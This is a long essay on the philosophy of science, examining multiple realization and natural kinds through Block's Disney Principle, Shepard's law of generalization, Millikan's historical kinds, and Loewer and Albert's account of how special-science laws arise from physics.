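Block's "Disney Principle" is the idea that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but a real thing needs more structure than a teacup to do either. The limits may be loose for a simple function. For example, an AND gate gives an output only when it receives both of its two inputs, and one could build it from cats, mice and cheese. Block thought that far fewer structures could think.

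Block could only guess at the limits on what can think. One guess was that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas can think, since neither seems able to hold the necessary structure. Another was that every thinker must either follow explicit rules, like a conventional computer program, or have a network of connections whose strengths change with use. The principle can apply to materials, as in the first guess, or to organization, as in the second. Block didn't expect anyone to be much impressed that all thinkers are partly solid, but he offered that guess as a stand-in for more interesting limits that scientists might discover.

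Selection and physical limits together produce more similarity than selection alone. Any eye that forms an image must bring light to a sensitive surface while preserving the information in it, so unrelated eyes share some principles of operation. The part that faces the world must also be transparent, and few materials are transparent enough. Selection requires only that the eye work, but physical limits leave few ways to make one that does. Block expected organization to vary less than materials, because both selection and physical law restrict organization, whereas only physical law restricts materials directly. He thought this difference was why multiple realization occurs at all.

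The Disney Principle also makes it less important to find out which traits are by-products. If every workable eye must have a certain feature, we can expect it in the next eye whether selection favored that feature or produced it as a by-product. But we have to know the limits on workable designs before we can use them, and Block admitted that we don't know how strong they are for minds. His argument gives us some reason to expect random pains to make Martians anxious, but we don't know how strong that reason is.

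### Pilots' teeth and missing hands

Block divided the properties of a multiply realized state into two sorts. D properties, named for "design" and "Disney", result from selection, learning or design working within physical limits. Realization properties are peculiarities of how a particular kind of creature is built.

One of his examples of a realization property comes from the Second World War, when pilots in unpressurized planes complained of toothache. American military dentists traced the pains to earlier dental work done without a local anesthetic. The sinuses expand at altitude, and stimulating the lining of the nose can recreate an old dental pain. Selection can hardly have favored this effect, because the conditions that produce it were so rare before modern technology. A creature that felt pain with a different kind of nervous system would probably lack the effect, unless it had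 inherited it from an ancestor it shared with us.

In another case, touching the cheek of a person who has lost a hand may produce a feeling of touch in the missing hand. The feelings are so orderly that one can draw a map of the hand on the cheek. The areas of the brain that receive signals from the hand and the cheek happen to lie side by side. When the hand's signals stop, signals from the cheek spread into the unused area.

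A Martian's brain might have its hand area next to its foot area, so we shouldn't expect touching its cheek to make it feel a missing hand. But if its brain also had a map of the body, and areas of the map spread into unused neighbors, touching its foot might produce that feeling. So how widely a finding applies can depend on how abstractly we describe it. Block himself allowed some chance that realization properties will recur, because there may be only a few ways to build something that feels pain.

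### Shepard's law of generalization

Block's best example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Suppose you try an unfamiliar fruit and like it. You will probably be willing to try another that looks almost the same, and less willing to try one that looks quite different. Shepard proposed in 1987 that the probability of generalizing falls exponentially with psychological distance, a measure of how different two things seem to the perceiver. Each additional unit of distance therefore reduces the probability by the same proportion. If it is 60 percent at one unit, it is 36 percent at two and about 22 percent at three.

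The data covered different species and senses, including colors seen by pigeons and Morse code signals heard by people. Block reprinted twelve of Shepard's curves, all close to exponential. Distance in these studies was either Euclidean, which is the length of a straight line between two points, or city-block, which is the sum of the differences along each dimension, like the length of a walk through a grid of streets.

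Psychological distance is hard to measure independently. According to *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, Shepard derived the distances from data about how often subjects confused the stimuli, then tested whether confusion fell exponentially with distance, as the law predicts. The test avoids circularity because his method, non-metric multidimensional scaling, needs only the order of the confusions, from most to least frequent. With enough stimuli and only a few dimensions, that order nearly fixes the distances but leaves open the shape of the curve relating confusion to distance, so the data could have failed to fit an exponential.

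Shepard also explained why a well-designed creature would generalize this way. As Shepard and Kannappan describe the theory, an individual assumes that a stimulus lies in a "consequential" region, whose members all have the same consequence. The individual doesn't know the region's location, size or shape, except that it includes this stimulus.

Suppose a bird has eaten a good berry, and berries differ only in color, along a single scale. The good berries occupy an interval on this scale of some unknown length *s*. If the interval is equally likely to be in any position that includes the first berry, the probability that it also includes a berry at distance *x* is 1 − *x*/*s* when *x* is less than *s*, and zero otherwise. An interval ten units long, for example, includes a berry two units away in 80 percent of its possible positions. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability density for each length,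 given that the first berry was good. Averaging over the lengths gives the probability *g*(*x*) that the second berry is good too:

*g*(*x*) = ∫ *p*(*s*) (1 − *x*/*s*) d*s*, with *s* running from *x* to infinity.

Suppose that before the bird ate anything, the probability of each length fell exponentially with length. A longer interval is more likely to include any given berry, so the good berry makes longer intervals more probable than before. The result is *p*(*s*) = (*s*/*μ*²)*e*^(−*s*/*μ*), where *μ* is the average length before the first berry. The integral is then exactly *g*(*x*) = *e*^(−*x*/*μ*), the curve that Shepard found. Other assumptions about the lengths usually give a similar curve. The bird needn't calculate anything, since a nervous system that responded in this way would choose berries well.

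The derivation doesn't mention neurons, so Block expected the law to hold for the next evolved creature and even for an all-purpose artificial intelligence. Later studies tested it on more varied stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports support from 605,019 human judgments about natural images. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez describes an experiment in which people made up names for novel objects, and the probability that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity. The subjects in these studies were again human, and even pigeons and people have a common ancestor, so the evidence for very differently built perceivers comes mainly from the derivation.

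Frank (2018) offered a rival explanation in *The Price equation program*, arguing that the exponential form follows simply from the shift invariance of any reasonable perceptual scale. Shift invariance means that it makes no difference where we put the scale's zero. If moving the zero only multiplies the whole curve by a constant, then equal steps must reduce generalization by the same proportion. This explanation needs no assumptions about regions or good design. If Frank is right, we have at least as much reason to expect the law to hold for Martians, but the law is no longer evidence of what selection does.

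Block conceded that Shepard's law is unusual, because one could discover it largely by thought experiment. A psychologist who wants to know whether pain impairs memory in Martians has no comparable derivation.

### Kinds that are relative and graded

These examples led Block to argue that whether pain is a kind depends on which property we want to project. Fodor and Kim had both asked the question without specifying one. The physical disjunction that is coextensive with perception is a kind relative to D properties such as Shepard's curve, but much less of one relative to realization properties such as feeling a missing hand. Kindhood also comes in degrees, because it depends on similarity, which comes in degrees.

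This answers Kim's dilemma that either pain and the disjunction of its physical realizers are both kinds or neither is. Block could accept that if one is a kind, so is the other, and say that both are kinds to the same degree, relative to the same properties. He thought that no fact then settles whether psychology reduces to physics, because the answer depends on which of these kinds a reduction has to connect. He accepted that evolved perception is a multiply realized scientific kind, but saw no reason to believe that there is a science of all possible perception, unless physical law turns out to limit perceivers in surprising ways.

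Block also used Donald Davidson's point that even "grue" is projectible when paired with a suitable predicate. An *emerire* is an emerald discovered before a certain date or a sapphire not discovered by then. Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, so if "grue" is defined with the same date, all emerires are grue. Block said that this generalization is arguably projectible, which would mean that projectibility belongs to hypotheses rather than to predicates by themselves.

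The emerire example is weaker than it looks because every emerire discovered before the date is an emerald, and green emeralds are not evidence that sapphires are blue. We believe the generalization because we already know that sapphires are blue. Clapp's example of having a mass of two grams makes the point better, since that property is projectible for acceleration but not for melting point.

Block held that any real resemblance makes a further one slightly more likely, even between secobarbital and diazepam. Both drugs produce sleep, and artificially produced sleep might itself cause cancer, so evidence that one drug causes cancer is slight evidence that the other does. Block admitted that we may be unable to define a real resemblance without using the idea of projectibility. We therefore can't use the principle to determine how much confidence to have in a new case.

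Block's view also weakens the connection Kim drew between projectible kinds and causes. Designers give pens a point, a roughly cylindrical shape and a flow of ink, so we can predict a good deal about a pen we haven't examined, but it doesn't follow that being a pen causes any of these features.

### Shapiro's corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that multiple realization and interesting laws tend to exclude each other. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design are not different realizations in any interesting sense, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one work differently, so they count as different realizations. But it is then hard to find anything that all corkscrews share except that they remove corks, which is true by definition.

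The same dilemma arises for pain. If its realizers work the same way, pain is not multiply realized, and if they work differently, there may be no laws about pain in general. *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* describes a similar tension between being multiply realized and appearing in many empirical generalizations. *Multiple realizations, diverse implementations and antireductionism* (2009) replies that one side of Shapiro's dilemma is harmless and the other begs the question.

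Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, looked for a counterexample in vision. When a dark area shades gradually into a light one, people see Mach bands, a thin dark stripe at one end of the gradient and a thin bright stripe at the other, though neither is in the light itself. Weiskopf says cats and horseshoe crabs perceive them too, although the crab has compound eyes with a loose tangle of nerve fibers and mammals have neatly layered retinas.

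The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which each active cell dampens its neighbors. Suppose that each of eight cells sends on the light it receives minus a fifth of what its two neighbors receive together, and that the light is even beyond both ends of the row:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light received | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
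| Signal sent on | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 24 |

The signal dips to 4 just before the gradient begins and rises to 26 where it ends. The arithmetic is the same whatever the cells are made of. The crab's cells inhibit each other with histamine and the mammal's with GABA, and engineers have built silicon retinas that use neither. Someone who knew that a new kind of eye had lateral inhibition could expect it to exaggerate edges in this way. Weiskopf notes that the standard explanation of Mach bands may be wrong, since they seem to be absent at sudden steps in brightness, where simple models of inhibition predict them. But these different eyes would still share lateral inhibition.

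Shapiro used the same case in 2004 to argue that evolution works under tight constraints, so there may be only a few ways to build a visual system. Weiskopf replied that the constraints are mostly on organization and leave many mechanisms possible. Their disagreement is partly about how to count realizations. Shapiro and Thomas Polger hold in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) that two watches are not distinct kinds of realization just because one has a slightly longer minute hand, and that anyone who appeals to multiple realization must explain which differences are relevant. How we count matters less for induction, because the prediction about edges depends on an organization that the eyes share.

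Shapiro could still say that the generalization is about lateral inhibition, not eyes. Weiskopf accepted that there may be few laws about a functional category as such, but proposed that such a category is a kind if it has a useful part in successful models of many different creatures. That is a good reason for scientists to keep the category, but it doesn't guarantee that its members share further properties.

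### Selection and the variety of mechanisms

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, objected that Shapiro had overlooked where multiple realization comes from. A variant spreads because of its effects on survival and reproduction, so natural selection can't favor one structure over another that has the same effects. Random mutation keeps producing new structures, and any that work well enough may survive. Rosenberg therefore thought it overwhelmingly probable that biological functions would come to have realizers that differ in how they work, whereas Papineau had used selection to explain why different realizers agree.

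Competition adds to the variety. When one organism finds a better way to do something, it changes the conditions for its rivals, and some evolve a response. Rosenberg illustrated the result with the claim that all genes are made of DNA. The claim had to be extended to include RNA after retroviruses were discovered, and he argued that prions, proteins that pass on their shapes, show that not every molecule with a hereditary function is a nucleic acid.

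Rosenberg conceded that, on his account, generalizations linking a function to a mechanism are true only for a time, and that exceptions accumulate. That time may be millions of years for eyes, but he expected it to be much shorter in the social sciences, where competitors respond to each other quickly. Such generalizations are not laws, and Shapiro had insisted that a science needs laws. Shapiro had suggested that functional categories are still useful for comparing different mechanisms, but Rosenberg answered that they would then have no role in explanation. Defenders of the special sciences would have to show how these sciences explain anything without laws of their own.

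Induction is less affected. A generalization that will fail in a million years is a good guide to next year if we know roughly how fast things change. Some explanations also still hold when the mechanism changes. Rosenberg quotes Philip Kitcher's explanation of why genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently. Chromosomes come in pairs, the members of a pair exchange segments, and exactly one member of each pair is then drawn. This explanation doesn't depend on what the chromosomes are made of, so it would also apply to an undiscovered hereditary material that went through the same process.

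### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Rosenberg expected the realizers of cognition to vary even more than those of digestion or cell division, because cognition is far more complex. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argued for nearly the opposite view in papers first circulated in 2021. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can perform it. Many devices can tell light from dark, but far fewer can recognize a dog from any angle. If the principle holds, two systems that perform the same hard task are likely to resemble each other inside.

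Their main evidence comes from artificial neural networks. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues compared networks that sorted pictures of objects into categories. The better a network sorted them, the better its internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains, though nobody had trained the networks on recordings from those neurons. However, the networks and monkeys shared more than the task, because engineers had based the networks' layered design partly on the visual cortex.

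The trend has not continued. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that as newer networks became more accurate at labeling a standard set of photographs, they became worse at predicting the responses of neurons in the same area. The networks relied on different visual features from those the neurons encode. Defenders of the principle can say that labeling photographs is not quite the task a monkey's visual system evolved to perform, but they would then have to say in advance which tasks are similar enough.

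Experiments on a simpler task show how many solutions there can be. A circuit of nerve cells in the lobster controls part of its digestion with a steady rhythm. Weiskopf describes simulations by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder, who varied the cells and connections in a model of this circuit. About a fifth of the simulated circuits produced roughly the right rhythm, and 452,516 of them also met stricter criteria. Marder's laboratory later warmed a similar circuit from crabs. The rhythms were similar at ordinary temperatures but broke down differently from crab to crab in extreme heat. Selection had presumably favored a good rhythm at the temperatures crabs normally encounter, not a particular way of failing.

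The views of Rosenberg and of Cao and Yamins are easier to reconcile than they seem. Suppose a million designs can perform a task, but only 100,000 of them, or one in ten, also meet a new requirement. If meeting the requirement takes an extra part that can be made in 20 ways, there are 20 million possible designs, and one in ten of those is two million. A smaller share of designs then works, but the number that work is twice the original million. All two million may still have the same organization, which would support predictions about what depends on that organization but not about what depends on the extra part's material.

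## Kinds held together by common history

We should expect an unfamiliar thermostat to click as it turns off the heating if we learn that the factory built it from the same plans as ten others that clicked. Selection alone gives us no reason to expect this. The new thermostat will probably also weigh the same as the others and wear out in the same places, although nobody chose these features for their own sake. Copying preserves useless properties along with useful ones, so it can support many more predictions than selection for a single function.

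Millikan argued in 1999 that biology, psychology and the social sciences depend largely on historical connections among the members of a kind. She called them historical sciences and denied that there are any special sciences in Fodor's sense, meaning sciences whose laws hold across many unlike realizers.

### Eternal and historical kinds

For Millikan, a natural kind must support many generalizations, and there must be a reason why it does. A zoologist who finds the kidneys in one leopard frog knows roughly where they are in the others. In *Reply to Boyd on "Historical Kinds and the 'Special Sciences'"* (2014), Millikan says a single principle must explain, for each pair of members, why they are alike in a number of respects. The principle need not explain the properties themselves, just as someone who knows that one page is a photocopy of another knows why they match without having read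 either.

The members of an eternal kind share certain properties from which others follow by natural law. Pure samples of diethyl ether, wherever and whenever they exist, boil at the same temperature because their molecules have the same structure. The shared properties may include relations to other things, but not relations to particular individuals or places.

In a historical kind, causal connections among the members make them alike. Usually the members descend from one another or from the same models, and they have developed in the same continuing environment. Millikan's example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Workers built these cars from one plan, with the same materials and machines, so the cars had the same door handles and piston rings, and the same weaknesses. The fenders tended to rust out long before the rest of the body if the car wasn't kept in a garage, and the ball joints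 wore out well before the engine. A mechanic could learn all this from a few Valiants and apply it to others.

Customs also spread by copying. Guala (2023), in *Social kinds*, describes how revolutionary France required all travelers to keep to the right, and how Napoleon's army carried the rule across continental Europe. The army never reached Britain, so a Parisian could expect to find the rule in Brussels but not in London, for purely historical reasons.

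### Cats without tails

Cats are a historical kind, in which an animal is a cat because its parents were cats. "Cats have tails" is a good basis for prediction because most cats inherit tails from ancestors that had them. It can still have exceptions, such as Manx cats, which have no tail or only a stump. If cats were an eternal kind, the nature they share would guarantee every cat a tail.

Fodor had once explained the exceptions to special-science laws by multiple realization, since a few realizers of a property might fail to produce the usual effect. Millikan's explanation doesn't need different realizers. In 1999 she attributed the exceptions to imperfect copying and changing environments. In her reply to Boyd she attributed them to variety in the genes and surroundings of a kind's members, rather than to imperfect copying.

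The Manx cat fits the second explanation better. The mutation that shortens the tail began as a copying error, but later generations have copied it faithfully. If a Manx cat mates with an ordinary one, about half the kittens inherit the mutation. A breeder can therefore use common history to predict the exceptional short tails as well as the usual long ones.

### Boyd's property clusters

Millikan developed her view partly in response to Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991). Ian Hacking had objected that when a kind has no strict defining conditions, people rather than nature decide which resemblances count. Boyd answered that many such kinds are homeostatic property clusters. In such a cluster, mechanisms cause the properties to occur together often, somewhat as the body's responses to heat and cold keep its temperature steady.

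A member can lack some of the properties, and it may be unclear whether some cases belong to the kind. Boyd thought that removing this vagueness with a stricter definition would be a mistake. One species becomes two through intermediate populations, which a sharp boundary would hide. His main example of a mechanism was interbreeding, which moves genes between populations and so helps keep the properties of a species together.

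Millikan agreed that species are clusters but gave a different account of what unites them. In a 1989 paper, Boyd had said that some of the properties may favor the others. Millikan replied that if this happened within each animal by natural law, species would be eternal kinds, and people just like us on a distant planet would belong to *Homo sapiens*. She located the homeostasis in the gene pool. A new gene can persist only if it works with many different combinations of the genes already there, and this keeps a species stable over generations. Interbreeding can't be the whole explanation, because asexual species are stable too.

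Godman's disagreement with Boyd affects how far we can project. In *Scientific Realism with Historical Essences*, she considers a tiger look-alike with no tiger ancestors. She says we may not assume it shares further properties with tigers, however many similarities we have noticed. She also criticizes Boyd for allowing several different mechanisms to maintain the same cluster of properties, because the cluster then doesn't determine what belongs to the kind.

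Godman's verdict is too strict if the similarities go deep enough. If the explorers found that the animals had the same genes as tigers, they would have excellent reason to expect the same blood chemistry. Matthen makes a related objection in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*. Benji the tiger has stripes because he inherited certain genes from his parents. If someone could have implanted those genes in him, it would not have mattered whether his parents had stripes. Tigers may therefore be alike for much the same reason as pieces of gold, which share an atomic structure.

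Millikan's photocopy example suggests an answer. Benji has stripes because of his genes, which match those of other tigers because of common descent. A zoologist who expects an unborn cub to have stripes usually has not examined its genes but knows that its mother is a tiger. In such cases, history is the best available evidence of shared structure, though someone who has already examined the structure does not need it.

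Descent from common ancestors can also produce differences. Bertrand Russell thought that after hearing half a dozen seals bark, we could safely conclude that seals bark. Matthen says this would be rash if all six were male, because mating and competition can maintain differences between the sexes. Godman adds that much of this variation is systematic and can support predictions. A zoologist who has studied both sexes in one seal colony can expect similar differences in another.

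### Humans, Martians and robots

Millikan concluded that there can be no single psychology of humans, Martians and robots. She starts from the version of functionalism that defines psychological states by a whole network of laws. Every creature with such states obeys those laws, but only by definition, so a discipline that worked out the laws would be a priori, like a branch of mathematics.

An empirical science of all minds would have to discover something they have in common besides fitting the same network. Millikan held that fitting the same network is no reason to expect this. For example, biologists have used economists' models of bargaining to describe the evolution of animal behavior. If an economist then discovers something about wage negotiations that doesn't follow from the model, we learn nothing about the animals from it.

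Copying could explain why humans and Martians shared psychological principles, but they have no common ancestors, and neither species learned from the other. Robots would need a third psychology, unless their designers copied the principles from humans or Martians. Millikan also answered Papineau's appeal to selection by arguing that selection for a function explains why creatures share that function, not why they should share others. She didn't think a common ecological niche would help, because a species creates its niche as it evolves. If the niche came first, she argued, we would expect house flies to have responded to ours by getting smarter, and they haven't.

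She also listed ape psychology as a separate science, which is harder to justify. Humans and chimpanzees had common ancestors roughly six or seven million years ago. By her own standard, a finding about one species is some evidence about the other, though weaker than evidence from the same species.

Kim also thought that humans and Martians need separate theories, but his reason was that different physical mechanisms realize their mental states. Millikan's is that nothing connects the two species, so even if their psychologies turned out to be alike, we could not have relied on that in advance. Her argument doesn't undermine generalizations about people whose brains work differently, since all people belong to one historical kind. She noted that people are born with similar basic desires but learn different ways to satisfy them. Some get what they want from others by charm, some by threats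 and some by tears. We can therefore predict what a lonely person will look for more safely than how they will look for it.

### Beliefs that spread by learning

Marc Ereshefsky has argued that a kind held together by common history can be multiply realized, even though animals that inherit many of the same properties usually inherit the same mechanisms too. In most four-limbed animals, gaps form between the digits because the cells there die, but in salamanders they form because the digits grow at a different rate from the tissue around them. The digits still have a common evolutionary origin, so Ereshefsky counts them as one kind with two realizations.

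Marion Godman replies in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* that when evolution replaces the mechanism behind a trait, the trait usually supports fewer predictions. For example, salamanders and ducks both inherited their limbs from a distant ancestor, but the limbs now have few other properties in common.

She thinks culture is different because social learning can copy the same content in different physical forms. Her main example comes from the anthropologist Linda-Anne Rebhun's work in northeast Brazil. People there recognize an illness called *peito aberto*, or "open chest", in which a woman's compassion and suppressed anger push her chest open and let in harmful influences. To diagnose it, a healer measures a string twice against the patient's forearm and then tries to close it around her chest, but the ends never meet.

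A grandmother's story, a patient's gestures and a healer's string can all carry this knowledge, though they share no physical property that would interest an anthropologist. Someone who knows the tradition can predict who will fall ill, what will set off the illness and which treatment people will recommend. Some predictions go beyond what people teach each other. For example, sufferers learn to visit a faith healer, but an observer may discover that the relief is only temporary.

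The predictions hold only where the tradition has spread, and they become less detailed as its branches diverge. All Buddhist traditions honor the Buddha, his teaching and the community of followers. Godman expects Buddhism as a whole to support fewer generalizations than East Asian Buddhism, and East Asian Buddhism to support fewer than Soto Zen, one of its schools.

Godman's examples show that a kind can have many physical forms and still support many predictions. They don't settle the dispute about pain, because the stories and strings vary physically but the believers are all human. If Martians learned Buddhism from us, we could expect them to repeat its teachings, but not to be calmed by meditation, since that depends on how Martians work. Godman herself doubts that there will ever be a science of pain, eyes or thought in general.

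### Separate origins

Guala thinks social scientists can generalize even across societies with no common tradition. He points out that many institutions have several functions, and that these functions affect each other in similar ways wherever they occur together. For example, a ruler who leads an army usually collects taxes too. Guala calls such institutions multi-functional kinds.

Money is one of his main examples. People use it both to pay and to save, and Gresham's law depends on both uses. Coinage began independently in China and around the Aegean, and writers in both places complained that bad coins were driving out good ones. In Aristophanes' *The Frogs*, the Athenians use bad new coins in place of their fine old ones. In the second century BC, the Chinese statesman Jia Yi warned that illicit coins were multiplying while proper ones disappeared.

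A defender of Millikan could say that common descent still explains the agreement, because Greeks and Chinese belong to one species and share its psychology. Guala answers that belonging to the species is only an indirect cause. People existed long before coins, and the pattern appears only when coins of unequal quality have the same face value. But examples from human societies can't rule out that the pattern also depends on something peculiar to human psychology.

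Wings are a clearer test, because the last common ancestor of moths and eagles had none. Godman uses them to show how much history contributes to induction. An entomologist who finds tiny overlapping scales on the wings of a few moths can expect them on the next moth, with exceptions such as the clearwing moths, whose wings are largely bare. Flight does not require scales. Moths inherited them from an ancestor that eagles do not share, so the entomologist would be wrong to expect them on an eagle.

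Yet moths and birds share a similarity that they did not inherit. Their wingbeats per second, multiplied by the height through which their wingtips move and divided by their speed, give similar values. A bird that beats its wings 5 times a second, moves the tips through 0.6 meters and flies at 10 meters per second has a value of 5 × 0.6 ÷ 10, or 0.3. A moth with 25 beats a second, a stroke of 0.06 meters and a speed of 5 meters per second also has a value of 0.3. In 2003 Graham Taylor, Robert Nudds and Adrian Thomas reported that birds, bats and insects converge on values between 0.2 and 0.4 when cruising. Dolphins and fish have similar values for their tail beats.

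The definition of a wing doesn't mention this ratio, but someone who had measured only birds could have predicted it for moths. This wouldn't have been a lucky guess, because flapping is usually most efficient in this range. Separately evolved systems can therefore share a property that is neither part of their common function nor a result of copying.

Millikan allowed that unrelated species in similar niches often resemble each other, presumably for good reason, but thought such comparisons too occasional to amount to laws. Winged animals partly support her, since studying one moth tells us hundreds of facts about another moth but very few about an eagle. But she also wrote that a single science of rational beings as such is "quite out of the question", and a lack of common history is not enough to establish that, because her own "eternal kinds" are unified by natural law rather than descent.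 To rule out a general psychology, she would also have to show that no law makes differently built minds alike in the way that the laws of aerodynamics make wingbeats alike.

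## How physics can yield regularities across different realizers

Moths and birds flap their wings in similar proportions because the same laws of fluid flow apply to both. If physicists could explain in a similar way why other systems made of different materials behave alike, we would have a reason to expect a new realizer to behave like the old ones. In his 1997 reply to Kim, Fodor remarked that "unimaginably complicated to-ings and fro-ings of bits and pieces" somehow produce stable large-scale properties, but he had no idea how to explain this. He suspected that Kim was really bothered by the question of why there is anything except physics. Fodor admitted that he did not know the answer, or even how to think about it, and suggested that the question was about as hard as why there is anything at all.

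Gresham's law illustrates the difficulty. Every particle in a coin, a bank clerk or a vault moves according to the forces on it, and none of these forces depends on whether the particle is part of money. Yet in very different economies the particles end up arranged so that good coins are hoarded and bad ones circulate. Loewer asked how the particles could "know" that they have to enforce Gresham's law.

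### Loewer's two worlds

Loewer traced the puzzle to three beliefs that Fodor held jointly. The first is that everything the special sciences study consists of physical things. The second is that the basic laws of physics are complete, so they determine how any isolated system will develop, or at least the chances of each outcome. The third is that the special sciences have laws that do not reduce to those of physics.

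The last belief has two readings. On the metaphysical reading, Gresham's law is a basic law of the world, in addition to the laws of physics. On what Loewer calls the "light" reading, economists have their own concepts and evidence, but physical facts and laws make Gresham's law a law. Loewer thought that Fodor, when pressed, chose the metaphysical reading. He had often heard Fodor tell a story in which God hands the angels a list of psychological laws. The angels ask which physics God would like, and God replies that he doesn't care, as long as those laws come out true.

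Loewer argues against the metaphysical reading by comparing two worlds with the same physical facts and physical laws. In one, Gresham's law is a basic law of economics, and in the other, economics has no basic laws.

1. The physical facts determine all the facts about money, so the same coins circulate and the same coins disappear in both worlds. The extra law isn't needed to make the pattern hold.
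2. The worlds also agree about what would have happened in other physically possible circumstances. If a careful government had issued bad money, people would have hoarded gold in both worlds or in neither.
3. Economists in either world can therefore explain why gold coins disappeared in Germany in the 1920s by citing the flood of paper money.
4. Economists in both worlds have the same evidence, so they are equally justified in their predictions, like Loewer's two scientists who disagreed about metaphysics.

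The extra law would matter only to claims about what would happen if physics were different. Perhaps Gresham's law would still hold in a universe of purely Newtonian particles, but no experiment could test this. Loewer concluded that basic laws of economics would be unnecessary, and more puzzling than the regularities they were supposed to explain.

The argument depends on physics being complete. Nancy Cartwright has objected that the evidence for basic physical laws comes from very simple systems in very special circumstances. Loewer answered that a Nobel Prize is waiting for anyone who shows that the laws fail in large systems. If physics is complete, the argument succeeds against basic laws of economics, but it doesn't explain why there are regularities about money for economists to find.

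Philip Kitcher's example of birth records tests any such explanation. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London every year for 82 years. If a majority of boys and a majority of girls had been equally likely each year, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 5 × 10²⁴. Kitcher imagined tracing the physical details of every conception. This would account for each birth, and so for each year's total, but the 82-year run would still look like a gigantic coincidence.

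The biologist R. A. Fisher had a better explanation. If one sex is scarcer among adults, parents who tend to produce that sex will have more grandchildren than average, and the tendency will spread until the numbers are even. Boys are more likely than girls to die in childhood, so equal numbers of adults require more boys at birth.

Loewer replied that a basic law of biology would not make the run any less of a coincidence, because the run already follows from the physical facts and laws. But he thought Kitcher was partly right. The laws of motion determine what follows from each starting condition, but not which starting conditions are probable. Without those probabilities, nobody can distinguish a likely outcome from a fluke.

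### A gas in a box

Suppose a thin wall confines a gas to the left half of a box, and someone removes the wall. The gas soon fills the whole box, although the laws of motion don't require it to. The exact positions and velocities of all the molecules make up the gas's microstate, and some microstates would put every molecule back in the left half of the box after a minute. In *Physics and Chance*, the philosopher David Albert makes the same point about a rock drifting through empty space. Newton's laws allow the rock to break up into statuettes of the British royal family, if its particles are moving in just the right ways.

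Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs dealt with such microstates in the nineteenth century by adding a uniform probability distribution, which favors no microstate over any other. Once the gas has had time to mix, each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the box. The probability that ten molecules are all in the left half is 1 in 1,024, and for 100 molecules it is about 1 in 10³⁰. A liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so nobody will ever see it gather on one side.

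This explains a regularity that has an enormous number of realizers. The starting microstates don't need a special arrangement in common, because the gas will fill the box from almost any arrangement. The explanation also covers different gases. Someone who had tested only helium could expect argon to fill the box too, though more slowly, since argon atoms are ten times as heavy and move about a third as fast at the same temperature.

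There is a complication about the past. The laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so a uniform distribution over the present microstates of a half-melted ice cube implies that it will probably be smaller in ten minutes, but also that it was probably smaller ten minutes ago. To avoid this absurd result, Loewer (2011), in *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics*, adopts a proposal of Albert's that combines three assumptions:

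- the basic laws of motion;
- the "past hypothesis" that the universe began with very low entropy, a quantity that rises as heat and matter spread out;
- a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that beginning.

Together these assign a probability to every statement about the physical history of the world. Loewer conjectured that all the regularities of the special sciences follow from them. For Gresham's law, the probability that good money disappears should be high, given that there are human societies with money, laws and markets, and that a government has introduced bad money. Loewer's answer to Fodor is that there are other sciences "because there is physics".

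Albert treated the birth records in the same way. We start from the uniform distribution, assume that people, cities and whatever else Fisher took for granted exist, and ask whether a long run of male years is likely. If it is, Fisher has in effect shown that any other result would have been a coincidence, like a gas gathering in one corner of its container. Albert also considered a version of quantum mechanics by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, in which random jumps happen at a fixed rate everywhere. Those jumps might provide the probabilities needed without any distribution over starting conditions.

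The evidence for the conjecture comes mostly from simple systems. Albert pointed out that the distribution that accounts for melting ice also gives the right statistics for the jerky motion of dust specks in air and the directions in which balanced pencils fall. These systems are far simpler than an economy, and he granted that nobody will ever calculate the birth statistics of London from the motions of particles. In the earlier model of jade, the result depended entirely on the geologist's starting probabilities. If Albert and Loewer are right, objectively correct starting probabilities exist for both jade and Martian pain, although no psychologist can work them out.

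### Rabbits and conspiracies

Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, doubted the conjecture. Their main example is Malthus's law, by which a population starting at *P*₀ and growing at a constant rate *r* reaches *P*₀*e*^(*rt*) after time *t*. A hundred rabbits growing at a rate of 0.5 per year would number about 165 after one year and 272 after two. It can seem like a conspiracy that the particles in the rabbits behave in a way that produces these numbers.

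Albert and Loewer hope to show that no conspiracy is necessary because the numbers are physically probable. Callender and Cohen reply that nobody knows whether they are. Physicists assign probabilities to the positions and momenta of particles, whereas ecologists assign them to things like the number of one-year-old females, and an outcome can be typical under one description but not under another. For example, twenty coin tosses with eleven heads are ordinary as a sequence of heads and tails. If women made all twenty tosses, the same sequence may be very unusual as a record of who tossed the coin.

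If Malthus's law turned out to be physically improbable, Albert and Loewer would have to regard its success so far as luck, however much ecologists relied on it. They might also have to accept as a law some physically probable generalization that ecologists had considered and rejected. Callender and Cohen objected that ecologists would then have no say in what the laws of ecology are.

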